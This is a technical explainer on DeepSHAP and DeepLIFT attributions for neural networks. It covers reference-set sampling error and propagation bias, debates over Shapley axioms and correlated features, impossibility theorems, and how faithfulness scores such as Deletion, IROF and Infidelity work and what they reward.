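DeepSHAP's attributions can be wrong for two reasons. First, the references are usually a random sample from a larger data set, so the attributions averaged over them differ somewhat from the average over all the data. This sampling error shrinks as the sample grows. Second, the propagation rules compute some single-reference Shapley values incorrectly, and using more references does not remove this bias.

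If σ is the standard deviation of a feature's single-reference attributions, the typical sampling error with n random references is σ/√n. Using 100 references instead of one therefore reduces the error to a tenth, and reducing it tenfold again requires 10,000.

In the example, suppose half of a large data set has the values (0, 0) and the other half (1, 0). DeepLIFT's attribution for x₁ is then 1.33 for half of the references and 0 for the rest, so its standard deviation is 0.67. With unlimited references, DeepSHAP gives x₁ an attribution of 0.67 instead of 0.75, a bias of 0.08. The last column combines the standard deviation and the bias into a root mean square error.

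| Number of references | Typical sampling error | Bias | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The two errors are equal at 64 references. Going from 10 to 100 references halves the combined error, but going from 100 to 1,000 reduces it by only about a fifth and again takes ten times as much computation. The number of references at which the two errors are equal depends on the network and the data, and nobody knows the bias for a large network.

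Users can measure the sampling error by repeating the calculation with new random references. Chen and colleagues recommend this check and found that 1,000 references gave consistent attributions. However, consistent attributions can still be wrong, because every repetition has the same bias.

Only better rules can reduce the bias. Chen and colleagues describe Rescale and RevealCancel as members of one family of rules. Each rule sorts a unit's inputs into K groups, computes the exact Shapley value of each group, and divides that value within the group in proportion to the weighted inputs. Rescale uses one group and RevealCancel uses two. The rule would be exact for the unit if each input had its own group, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with K. Even if the rule were exact for each unit, combining the layers could introduce errors.

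The 2019 paper includes a small test of this idea on the function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 100), with a reference of zero and 100 random inputs. A variant of RevealCancel came much closer to the exact Shapley values than Rescale did, and slightly closer than the original RevealCancel. Chen and colleagues still used Rescale for most of their experiments and called for more tests of RevealCancel.

Another method, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), passes probability distributions through the network instead of single values. According to Chen, Covert and colleagues, it is less biased than DeepLIFT but needs up to about d² evaluations of the model for d features. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so explaining one could take more than 600,000 evaluations. DASP also supports fewer types of layers.

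Because of the bias, Chen and colleagues recommend DeepSHAP for debugging models and finding scientific leads to study further. For high-stakes decisions, they think it may be better to run an exact method to completion or to use a model that people can interpret directly.

### Cost and the number of references

DeepSHAP runs DeepLIFT once per reference. Each run takes three passes, so 100 references take 300. The forward pass on the explained input is the same for every reference, so programs can store its result and reuse it. That leaves 201 passes, 67 times as many as a single DeepLIFT run. The backward passes cannot be merged, because the multipliers depend on the reference.

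Averaging integrated gradients over a reference set takes even more computation, because every reference needs its own path. With 500 steps per path and 100 references, that means 50,000 gradient calculations. The expected gradients method avoids this by drawing a random reference and one random point on its path for each gradient calculation, but the random points add to the sampling error.

Published experiments mostly use between 20 and 1,000 references. In 2019, Chen and colleagues used 1,000 random references for photographs and health records, but 20 for a simulated data set. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, the preprint of the 2022 article, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) report using 1,000 references for photographs and health records, and 100 for handwritten digits, loan applications and breast cancer data. They do not explain why they used ten times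 as many references for some tasks as for others.

Chen, Covert and colleagues consider random selection safe for large reference sets. For small sets, they suggest k-means clustering, which groups similar examples, so that the references cover the data more evenly. If the references are the centres of these groups, the problem of the averaged reference can return on a smaller scale, because each centre is an average. Using a real example from each group would avoid this.

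### How the choice of references changes the map

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee tested different references on a photograph classifier in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020). They used integrated gradients, which, like DeepLIFT, gives no credit to pixels that match the reference. With a black reference, the attribution map for a killer whale left out the black parts of the animal. With a reference of another colour, the method gave no credit to pixels of that colour instead.

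They compared four alternative references. The image that differs most from the input in every pixel gives each pixel some credit, but it contains much information about the input and so does not represent absence. A blurred copy of the input gives more credit to edges and fine texture, since smooth areas hardly change when blurred. Images of random noise, either uniform or centred on the input, match some of the input's pixels by chance, which leaves arbitrary gaps in the map. Averaging over many noise images fills these gaps.

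Sturmfels and colleagues point out that averaging over references still requires choosing a distribution to draw them from. Random noise and training photographs are both possible distributions, but they represent absence differently. With noise images, which contain no objects, the attributions explain why the network detects a dog rather than noise, while with training photographs, which contain other objects, they explain why this image scores higher for "dog" than a typical photograph does. For tabular data too, the choice of reference can strongly affect the quality of attributions, and no single choice is best for all data sets.

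Using training data as references can reveal evidence that a blank reference misses. The empty centre of a handwritten 0 helps to distinguish it from other digits, but DeepLIFT with a blank reference gives the centre no credit because the blank image is empty there too. When Chen and colleagues used a set of digits as references, their map credited the empty centre, which they attribute to many other digits having ink there.

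Training photographs may also have a drawback as references. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients, which also averages over training examples, often gives too much credit to irrelevant background. A possible reason is that almost every background pixel differs from the corresponding pixel in most other photographs, so the method can assign credit anywhere in the image. DeepSHAP could have the same problem. Crediting the background is a mistake only if the network ignores it.

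In other settings, users choose the references to ask a specific question. Chen and colleagues trained a network to predict death within 15 years from a US health survey and explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man. With 1,000 people from the whole survey as references, his age and gender dominated the explanation. With 1,000 men over 60 as references, gender had no effect, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. Neither explanation is more correct, but the comparison with older men is probably more useful to a doctor, since the patient cannot change his age or gender.

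They then tested the effect of the references on 1,137 men aged 62 to 75. They replaced features with the group's average values, in order of attribution, and recorded how quickly the prediction changed. References from the same age group ordered the features much better than references from the whole survey. However, the test favoured these references because it measured changes towards the average older man, and only they define attributions relative to older men. The result confirms that references should match the intended comparison, but it does not identify a best reference set for image classifiers, where the intended comparison is rarely so clear.

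### What Chen and colleagues found in their tests

Only one experiment in these papers directly compares using one reference with using many. Chen and colleagues explained a network with 75.56% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using either a single black image or 1,000 random training images as references. They showed attribution maps for a dark aeroplane, a dark horse and a dark ostrich. They also grouped each image's pixels by brightness and added up the attributions in each group.

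The dark pixels received little credit with the black reference, despite their large number, but a large share with 1,000 references. Integrated gradients and a sampling method produced the same difference, so the difference comes from the reference and not from DeepLIFT's rules.

This experiment shows that using many references corrects a known fault of the black reference. It is weaker evidence that doing so makes explanations more faithful, because Chen and colleagues chose three images that suited their point and did not test whether the network relied on the dark pixels. They also did not try a different single reference, such as a grey image or one random photograph, which might have avoided much of the problem with far less computation.

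Their numerical tests instead compare DeepSHAP with methods that work for any model: LIME, KernelSHAP and IME, which estimates Shapley values by sampling random orders of the features. For these tests, Chen and colleagues extended DeepSHAP to chains of different models, such as a neural network whose outputs feed into a set of decision trees. The averaging proof applies to such chains because it holds for any model. The extension passes credit between models the same way DeepLIFT's multipliers pass it between layers. Single-reference Shapley values can be computed exactly for decision trees, so only the neural networks need the Rescale approximation.

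| Task | References | Speed of DeepSHAP | Quality of its attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten zeros | 100 | About ten times faster than the other methods | Better than KernelSHAP and LIME, similar to IME |
| Predicting loan repayment | 100 | Several orders of magnitude faster than KernelSHAP and IME, about ten times faster than LIME | Close to the best methods, much better than LIME |
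| Simulated data with correlated features | 20 | Generally fewer model evaluations than KernelSHAP and IME | Slightly better than KernelSHAP and IME |

For the handwritten zeros, the researchers replaced the 10% of pixels with the highest positive or negative attributions with their average over the references, and measured how much the prediction changed. They repeated this 20 times with five images each. The sampling methods used 100,000 samples, so DeepSHAP's advantage over KernelSHAP was not due to KernelSHAP using very few samples. Chen and colleagues suspect that the default settings of the KernelSHAP software may have distorted some of its maps.

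The loan test used 1,000 applicants and 22 features to imitate a bank whose model uses a fraud score and a credit score from other companies. DeepSHAP can explain this chain of models without any company sharing its model, if they all use the same references. The sampling methods need access to every model in the chain.

In the simulated data, 60 features formed groups of three that were almost perfectly correlated, and only one feature in each group affected the outcome. Chen and colleagues hid all features and then restored them in order of attribution. The model's accuracy recovered slightly faster with DeepSHAP's order than with the orders from KernelSHAP and IME. Chen and colleagues suspect that random noise worsened the results of KernelSHAP and IME, which rely on sampling.

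These results make DeepSHAP a good choice over sampling methods when speed matters. They do not justify the extra computation it needs compared with DeepLIFT, because none of the numerical tests included the same method with a single reference.

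## What the Shapley axioms guarantee and what they leave open

DeepSHAP averages over many references to get closer to marginal Shapley values, so whether its extra computation is justified depends partly on how well those values explain a model. By Shapley's theorem, the exact Shapley values of a fixed game are the only division of credit that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the dummy axiom and additivity. But the single-reference, marginal and conditional games replace absent features in different ways, so they have different Shapley values, all of which satisfy the axioms.

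### One model, three games

Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with two correlated features, x and y. The model is f(x, y) = y², which does not depend on x. In the data, the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2) are equally common, and the row (5, 5) is extremely rare. The input to explain is (5, 5), where the output is 25, compared with an average of about 2.5 over the data.

| Game | Value with neither feature | Only x | Only y | Both | Attribution of x | Attribution of y |
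|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reference (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 24 |
| Marginal | 2.5 | 2.5 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Conditional | 2.5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 11.25 | 11.25 |

In the single-reference and marginal games, adding x changes nothing, so x gets no credit. In the conditional game, learning x raises the expected output to 25, just as learning y does, because x = 5 occurs only with y = 5. The two features therefore share the credit equally.

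The values in the conditional row also satisfy the dummy axiom, because x is a dummy only in the model, not in that game. Chen, Covert and colleagues warn against confusing axioms about the game with axioms about the model. A user who reads that Shapley values give no credit to unused features will probably take this to mean features the model doesn't use, but conditional values can give credit to those features.

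Sundararajan and Najmi therefore looked for a uniqueness theorem about the model itself. They added two axioms to the usual four, because infinitely many methods satisfy those four when features are continuous. Affine scale invariance requires that changing a feature's units or zero point leaves its attribution unchanged. Demand monotonicity requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its attribution. Under some technical conditions, only single-reference Shapley values satisfy all six. Marginal values keep several of these properties because averaging over references preserves them.

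Integrated gradients also has a uniqueness theorem, which replaces demand monotonicity with proportionality. Proportionality requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero, attributions must be proportional to the features' values. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (5, 1), the output is 216. Integrated gradients divides it into 180 and 36, in the ratio 5 to 1, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. Neither theorem shows which division is better, because the two theorems assume different axioms.

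### Correlated features and the choice of game

Researchers disagree about which game to use when features are correlated. As Sarpong and Commey summarise the dispute, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend marginal values for almost all purposes because conditional values confuse association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management. They object that marginal values depend on the model's output for combinations of features that never occur, which can give highly correlated features implausibly large attributions.

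A linear model used by Chen, Janizek and colleagues shows how correlation shifts credit between features. The model is f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, the input is (1, 1, 1), and each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The marginal Shapley values are (1, 2, 3), whatever the correlations. The conditional values change if x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of ρ. Learning that x₂ = 1 then raises the expected value of x₃ from 0 to ρ, so x₂ adds 2 + 3ρ if it comes before x₃, but 2 − 2ρ if it comes after. The conditional value of x₂ is the average of these, 2 + ρ/2, and the same calculation gives 3 − ρ/2 for x₃. As ρ approaches 1, both values approach 2.5, although their coefficients are still 2 and 3.

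Conditional values are also hard to estimate. The simplest method is to average the outputs for all data rows that match the present features, but often the only matching row is the input being explained. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if each of the input's feature values is unique in the data, the first feature to enter gets all the credit in every order, so all features end up with equal attributions. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. The conditional values gave credit to the other seven as well, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would have made all ten attributions identical. Counting near matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how close a match must be. The problem would be worse for photographs, which have far more features.

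Chen, Janizek and colleagues defend both games as answers to different questions, as their loan and gene experiments illustrated. They also found that changing the model can provide some of the benefit of conditional values. Unlike the sparse model in their gene experiment, elastic net regression spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, and marginal values recovered more of the 40 true genes with it than with the sparse model. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional values took six hours on a laptop.

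Another reply is to report both marginal and conditional values. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) combines them in one explanation. In the y² example, a reader who saw both would know that x's 11.25 comes entirely from its correlation with y.

Neither reply makes explanations stable when developers retrain a model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) offers a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The conflict arises because equally accurate models can rely on different features. If one model uses the first of two nearly identical features and another uses the second, a faithful ranking must change between them, unless it leaves the pair unranked. This matters to someone who wants to learn about the data, but DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP explain one trained network,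 so their attributions should change when the network uses different features.

### Are Shapley values a measure of importance?

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that both games have serious faults. They object that conditional values depend on which features the analyst lists. Suppose a group of features has value 1 if it contains both A and B, and 0 otherwise. A and B then each get 0.5. If the analyst also lists C, an exact copy of B, the conditional values become 0.67 for A and 0.17 each for B and C, because B and C provide the same information. A now seems more important, and B and C together seem less important than B did alone, although the predictions are the same.

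In the marginal game, a copy of a feature that the model ignores gets zero attribution and doesn't change the other features' attributions. But marginal values depend on how the model behaves on impossible inputs. If a model uses the features x₁, x₂ and their product x₃, nearly every replacement value for x₃ is inconsistent with x₁ and x₂, and the training data contain no such cases. Kumar and colleagues cite an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic ones that KernelSHAP creates, so that the explanations look fair.

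DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP run the network only on the input and the references, never on mixtures of the two, so the attack would not work on them in the same way. But the Shapley values they approximate are defined by the network's outputs on those mixtures.

Chen, Covert and colleagues reply that correlated features cause trouble for most explanation methods, and even for linear regression, where quite different coefficients can give the same accuracy. They regard the marginal and conditional games as two ways of dividing credit among correlated features when the data alone don't determine the split. Analysts could avoid choosing between the games by re-expressing the data as independent factors, for which both give the same values, but there is no obvious way to do this for photographs.

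Kumar and colleagues also find faults that remain when features are independent. If a model multiplies d independent features, each with an average of zero, every feature receives exactly 1/d of the output. For the values 10, 0.1 and 1, the output is 1 and each feature gets a third, even though 10 is a hundred times 0.1. The equal split makes sense as a measure of how necessary each feature is for an output that differs from the average, because replacing any of the three with random draws brings the expected output to zero. But it does not show which change to a feature would affect the output most.

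Kumar and colleagues trace this problem to additivity, the least intuitive of the axioms. Without it, a rule could ignore the model's details and split the total equally among all features that have any effect. They concede that such a rule would be useless for a linear model, but argue that Shapley values can be just as uninformative for a model that multiplies its features.

Their simplest example concerns people who want to improve their own score. A model gives a person with feature value x the score 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a standard normal distribution, so the average score is 0. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, so x receives an attribution of 2. That person might conclude that raising x would raise the score, but 2 is the maximum, and any change to x lowers it.

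The attribution is correct as an explanation of why the score is above average. Merrick and Taly, whom Kumar and colleagues discuss, suggest reading Shapley values as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than f(r)?", where r is a reference the user chooses. DeepLIFT fits this reading directly, and DeepSHAP averages the answers for many values of r. But users may not read attributions this carefully. In a study by Kaur and colleagues, many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output and trusted it too much when deciding whether a model was ready for use.

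### Irrelevant features with larger values than relevant ones

Huang and Marques-Silva judge Shapley values by a stricter standard from logic. They look for minimal sets of features that guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for some functions and inputs, a relevant feature has an exact Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions of arbitrarily many variables, where all inputs and outputs are 0 or 1.

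If the output can be any number, two features are enough to show the effect. Let the output be 1 whenever x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, let the output be 0 for x₂ = 1 and 4 for x₂ = 0. At the input (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output of 1, so x₂ is irrelevant. With the four possible inputs as references, the exact Shapley values are:

| Reference | Output at the reference | Shapley value of x₁ | Shapley value of x₂ |
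|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 | −1 | −2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The relevant feature gets 0 and the irrelevant one −0.5. Switching between the marginal and conditional games would not help, because they coincide when the features are independent, as they are here. The zero for x₁ is an average of −1 and 1, so it does not mean that x₁ never matters. The same cancellation can occur in DeepSHAP, and users can detect it by checking each reference's attributions before averaging them.

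*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that every tool built on Shapley values is fundamentally flawed. That goes further than the proofs, which show only that Shapley values do not measure relevance. Shapley values measure what moved the output away from its average, and in the example x₂ did move it, because learning that x₂ = 1 rules out the output of 4 and lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 0.5. The proofs also leave open how common such cases are, which *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* lists as a question for further research.

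*Explainability is NOT a Game* suggests that the fault comes from including groups of features that should be left out. If so, a different game can fix it. Let v(S) be 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values in the example are then 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Any irrelevant feature gets 0, because adding it to a group never creates a guarantee. However, v is hard to compute. For an image classifier, checking whether some pixels guarantee the label means checking that no setting of the other pixels would change it.

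### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

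The theorem concerns questions about the model's behaviour near the input, such as whether the output rises or falls when a feature increases slightly. A user who answers this question from the attributions alone has a lowest probability of being right over all models where the output rises, and another over all models where it falls. These two probabilities add up to at most 1, which is also the total for a coin toss.

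Two models with a single feature show why. Let the reference be 0 and the input 1:

f(x) = x

g(x) = min(3x, 2 − x)

Both outputs are 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so completeness gives x an attribution of 1 in both cases. But at the input, f is rising and g is falling. For models with more features, linearity allows the same construction on one feature at a time. The general proof shows that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model has both.

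The proof requires that the model class be flexible enough to contain such functions, which is true of ordinary ReLU networks, and that the references include values outside that neighbourhood. It does not apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer.

The theorem assumes that attributions depend only on the model's outputs, whereas DeepLIFT's also depend on how the network computes them. The example still applies to DeepLIFT, because any complete method must give x an attribution of 1. Using more references would not help, because for any reference set with values outside the neighbourhood, someone could design another pair of models with equal attributions and opposite slopes. DeepSHAP's extra computation therefore provides no guarantee for this kind of question.

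Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case, since a worst-case theorem might matter little if such models were rare. They took functions of the form axⁿ − x, with the power n fixed at 2 or more and the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution, and explained the input x = 1. When the average of xⁿ over the references is between ½ and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of cases.

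They then tested trained networks on eight tabular and image data sets. For each data set, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained 20 examples. To find the correct answers, they moved one feature at a time up or down by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing, both on whether raising a feature raised the output and on whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. On simple tabular data, the gradient and LIME could do better. On images, no method did much better than chance.

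The image result provides little evidence about attribution maps as people use them, because Bilodeau and colleagues tested individual pixels, and changing one pixel slightly usually has almost no effect on a classifier. A map may still highlight the right region even if its attributions for single pixels do not predict such small effects.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then testing the model directly. Running g at 0.9 and 1.1 is enough to show whether it rises or falls at x = 1. Direct testing requires many runs when the question involves many combinations of features, but it avoids inferences that attributions cannot support. The researchers cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for patients' survival. A value near zero can also result from effects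 that cancel, as with x₁ in the previous example. Attributions remain suitable for dividing the difference between the output and the reference output, the task that completeness fits.

### What theory says about DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP

The theorems above mostly concern exact Shapley values, which neither method computes. The 2025 survey by Deng and colleagues also covers theoretical work on propagation methods, of which the Taylor-interaction analysis is the most relevant here. It splits the change in output from the reference to the input into independent effects, which involve one feature each, and interaction effects, which involve several. An attribution method then amounts to a rule for distributing these effects among the features.

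The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₁²x₂ rises from 0 at the reference (0, 0) to 6 at the input (2, 1). Of this increase, 2 comes from x₁ alone and 4 from the interaction between x₁ and x₂. Occlusion, which replaces one feature at a time with its reference value and records the drop in output, counts the interaction twice.

| Method | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 2 + 4 = 6 | 4 | 10 |
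| Shapley value | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 + 2.67 = 4.67 | 1.33 | 6 |

The analysis sets three principles. The attributions must account for all effects, each effect must go only to the features involved in it, and those features must receive all of it. According to the survey, six of the fourteen methods studied satisfy all three: integrated gradients, expected gradients, exact Shapley values, DeepSHAP and both versions of DeepLIFT. Occlusion, gradient times input and LRP are among the eight that fail at least one.

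These principles favour DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP over some older methods but give no reason to prefer one of the two. They also don't specify how to divide an interaction. In the example, giving all 4 points to x₁ would also satisfy the principles.

The favourable result for Rescale cannot hold for whole networks in general. The networks F and G from the discussion of implementation invariance have the same outputs for all non-negative inputs, but at the input (3, 1) Rescale gives them the attributions (1.5, −0.5) and (2, −1). A network that computes F − G outputs 0 for all non-negative inputs, so neither feature has any effect on these inputs. At (3, 1), however, Rescale gives the features attributions of −0.5 and 0.5, which correctly sum to 0 although each should be 0.

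Better rules for each layer would not restore the guarantee, because the axioms can hold in every layer and still fail for the network as a whole. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the product x₁x₂x₃, with the reference (0, 0, 0) and the input (1, 1, 1). Each input's Shapley value is ⅓. If a network first computes x₁x₂ and then multiplies the result by x₃, exact Shapley values within each layer give half of the credit to x₃ and a quarter to each of the others. If the network starts with x₂x₃ instead, x₁ gets half. Both results violate symmetry, because the three inputs play the same role in the product.

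The survey lists Rescale as violating the axioms that Lundberg and Lee used to single out Shapley values. Rescale satisfies completeness and gives zero attribution to a feature that equals its reference value, but it fails consistency, which requires that a feature's attribution not fall when its contribution to every group of features stays the same or grows. Two networks with the same outputs must therefore have the same attributions, but Rescale gives F and G different attributions even though their outputs are the same. The survey's list of violations omits DeepSHAP, although with one reference DeepSHAP is the same calculation as Rescale.

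Deng and colleagues stress that such principles can rule out a method but cannot verify one, because no known set of conditions guarantees faithfulness. They still advise practitioners to favour Shapley-based methods for their theoretical support. That support applies to exact Shapley values, so it extends to DeepSHAP only to the extent that DeepSHAP's propagation errors are small.

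## How faithfulness scores work and what they reward

The theorems do not show how large DeepSHAP's propagation errors are in a real network, so researchers compare it with DeepLIFT by scoring both methods' attribution maps. A faithfulness score is a single number computed from a network, an image, a class and an attribution map. For most scores, researchers change parts of the image and check whether the network's output for that class changes as the attributions suggest. The definitions here follow *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, which applied all of these scores to both methods. The output f is the network's value for the predicted class before the final function turns such values into probabilities.

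### Scores that depend on the ranking

Deletion masks pixels step by step, from the highest attribution to the lowest, and averages the outputs along the way. If x₍ₖ₎ is the image with its k highest-ranked pixels masked, and L is the number of steps, then

Deletion = (1/L) Σₖ f(x₍ₖ₎)

When pixels are masked in "most relevant first" order, a low Deletion score is good, because masking the most important pixels should make the output fall quickly. Researchers also run Deletion with the least relevant pixels first, in which case a good map keeps the output high. The image comparison masks at most 15% of the pixels, since heavily masked images no longer resemble anything in the training data. The two orders therefore test only the top and bottom of the ranking, not the middle.

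Insertion starts with a fully masked image and restores pixels, usually the most relevant first. Restoring the top k of d pixels gives the same image as masking the bottom d − k, so Insertion with the most relevant pixels first would equal Deletion with the least relevant first if both ran through the whole image. They differ in practice because both stop early.

Both scores track only one class. Masking could leave f almost unchanged and still change the prediction if another class's score rises. Minimal Subset covers this case by counting how many top pixels the procedure must mask before the network predicts another class, or restore before it predicts the original class again.

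IROF (Iterative Removal Of Features) divides the image into about 100 segments, ranks them by average attribution and masks them one at a time. A map that highlights a few decisive pixels but is otherwise noisy can score well on Deletion and badly on IROF, while a blurry map that highlights the right region can do the opposite.

Impact Coverage masks nothing. It pastes an adversarial patch onto the image, which is a small picture designed to make the network predict a different class. If the patch P covers k pixels and T is the set of the k pixels with the highest attributions for the new prediction, then

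Impact Coverage = |T ∩ P| / |T ∪ P|

If half of the top pixels lie inside the patch, the score is ⅓. With the patch, the correct explanation is partly known, but only for predictions with a single, compact cause.

Two maps that rank the pixels in the same order get the same result on all these scores except IROF, where the attribution values affect the segment averages. For example, multiplying a map's top attribution by a thousand would not change its Deletion score.

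### Scores that depend on the values

Sensitivity-n, which Ancona and colleagues introduced, masks random groups S of n pixels each. It then correlates the groups' summed attributions with the drops in output:

Sensitivity-n = correlation of Σᵢ aᵢ (over i in S) with f(x) − f(x with S masked)

A perfect map would score 1 on Sensitivity-n. The image comparison uses only 100 random groups of pixels, a tiny fraction of those possible in a large photograph, so the result is noisy. Seg-Sensitivity-n masks random groups of segments instead and gives steadier results on large images.

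Because all groups have the same size, adding a constant to every attribution leaves Sensitivity-n unchanged. Doubling every attribution also leaves it unchanged, so Sensitivity-n does not test completeness. Sarpong and Commey list completeness as a separate faithfulness score, but methods designed to satisfy it pass automatically, so this score cannot distinguish DeepSHAP from DeepLIFT.

Infidelity measures squared differences instead of a correlation. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it for a random change I to the image:

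Infidelity = average of [ Σᵢ Iᵢmᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]²

Here mᵢ is an attribution per unit of change, like DeepLIFT's multiplier. If the change sets a group of pixels to the reference, Iᵢmᵢ is the attribution of pixel i. Infidelity then compares the same two quantities as Sensitivity-n, and a low value is good. The image comparison either replaces the whole image with noise or removes a random square, and draws 1,000 changes per image. Before scoring, it multiplies each map by the constant that fits best, so that methods with different scales are comparable. This constant can be negative, so reversing the sign of every attribution would not change the score.

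Yeh and colleagues tested whether low infidelity helps people. They used images with a photograph in one half and its caption in the other, and trained networks to recognise birds and frogs from one or the other. They then asked 16 people which of the two a network relied on. People were right 88% of the time with the explanation that minimised infidelity, compared with 47% to 53% for three other methods. The test favoured that explanation, because the researchers had optimised it for removing the left or right half of the image.

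Max-Sensitivity measures robustness, not correctness. It looks for the largest change in the attribution map when the image changes slightly:

Max-Sensitivity = max ‖a(x) − a(y)‖ over images y within a distance r of x

The image comparison estimates this by making 50 random changes and running the attribution method again for each one. Yeh and colleagues point out that a method that returns the same map for every image would get a perfect score.

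| Score | Change to the image | Good result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, most relevant first | Masks top pixels | Low | Top of the ranking |
| Deletion, least relevant first | Masks bottom pixels | High | Bottom of the ranking |
| Insertion, most relevant first | Restores top pixels | High | Top of the ranking |
| Minimal Subset | Masks or restores top pixels until the class changes | Low | Top of the ranking |
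| IROF, most relevant first | Masks top segments | Low | Ranking of segments |
| Impact Coverage | Adds a patch | High | Top of the ranking |
| Sensitivity-n and Seg-Sensitivity-n | Masks random groups | High | Values |
| Infidelity | Adds noise or removes squares | Low | Values |
| Max-Sensitivity | Changes pixels slightly | Low | Stability of the map |

### The score that Shapley values minimise

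Shapley values are the best solution to a particular least-squares problem. Let N be the set of all d features. Among all attributions that satisfy completeness, the Shapley values minimise

Σ_S w(S) [ Σᵢ φᵢ (over i in S) − (v(N) − v(N without S)) ]²

w(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ]

The outer sum runs over every group S except the empty and full groups, s is the size of S, and C(d, s) is the number of groups of that size. The bracket contains the error from predicting the drop in output by adding up the attributions of the removed features. The weights, which Lundberg and Lee derived for KernelSHAP, are largest for very small and very large groups.

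Yeh and colleagues proved that the Shapley values are the attributions with the lowest infidelity if the random change removes each group S with a probability proportional to w(S). The formula for w divides by zero for the full set, which amounts to giving that set unlimited weight and forces the attributions to satisfy completeness.

The three-feature game from the first section, with Shapley values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, illustrates this. With three features, every group of one or two has the same weight. The table compares the Shapley values with two alternatives. One gives feature 1 all the credit it should share with feature 2, as the Rescale rule can do with copied features. The other drops the completeness requirement.

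| Features removed | Drop in output | Sum for (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) | Sum for (1, 0, 0.4) | Sum for (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total squared error | | 1 | 2 | 0.4 |

The Shapley values have half the squared error of the lopsided split. The third set of attributions has an even lower error, although it sums to only 0.8 rather than the total of 1.4. Theory therefore predicts a win for Shapley values only when the score uses these weights and enforces completeness.

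The commonly used versions of Infidelity do not meet these conditions. When Yeh and colleagues removed groups with the Shapley weights, KernelSHAP had the lowest infidelity, as the proof requires. When they removed random squares, KernelSHAP scored 1.20 on MNIST and 5.78 on CIFAR-10, better than integrated gradients (1.88 and 16.03) but worse than an explanation optimised for removing squares (0.46 and 2.27). The explanation with the lowest infidelity depends on the kind of change, and for squares it is not the Shapley value.

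DeepSHAP may still have an advantage on Infidelity that is unrelated to Shapley values, because it averages DeepLIFT maps. For the same changes to the image, the squared error of an average prediction is at most the average of the individual squared errors. When the score is computed by masking groups of pixels, without rescaling the maps, DeepSHAP's infidelity therefore cannot exceed the average infidelity of the DeepLIFT maps it combines. A similar argument applies to Max-Sensitivity, because an average map cannot change more than its components change on average. However, DeepLIFT with a well-chosen single reference could score better than DeepSHAP. A useful control would be to average DeepLIFT over references with no theoretical justification, such as noise images, and see how much of the advantage remains.

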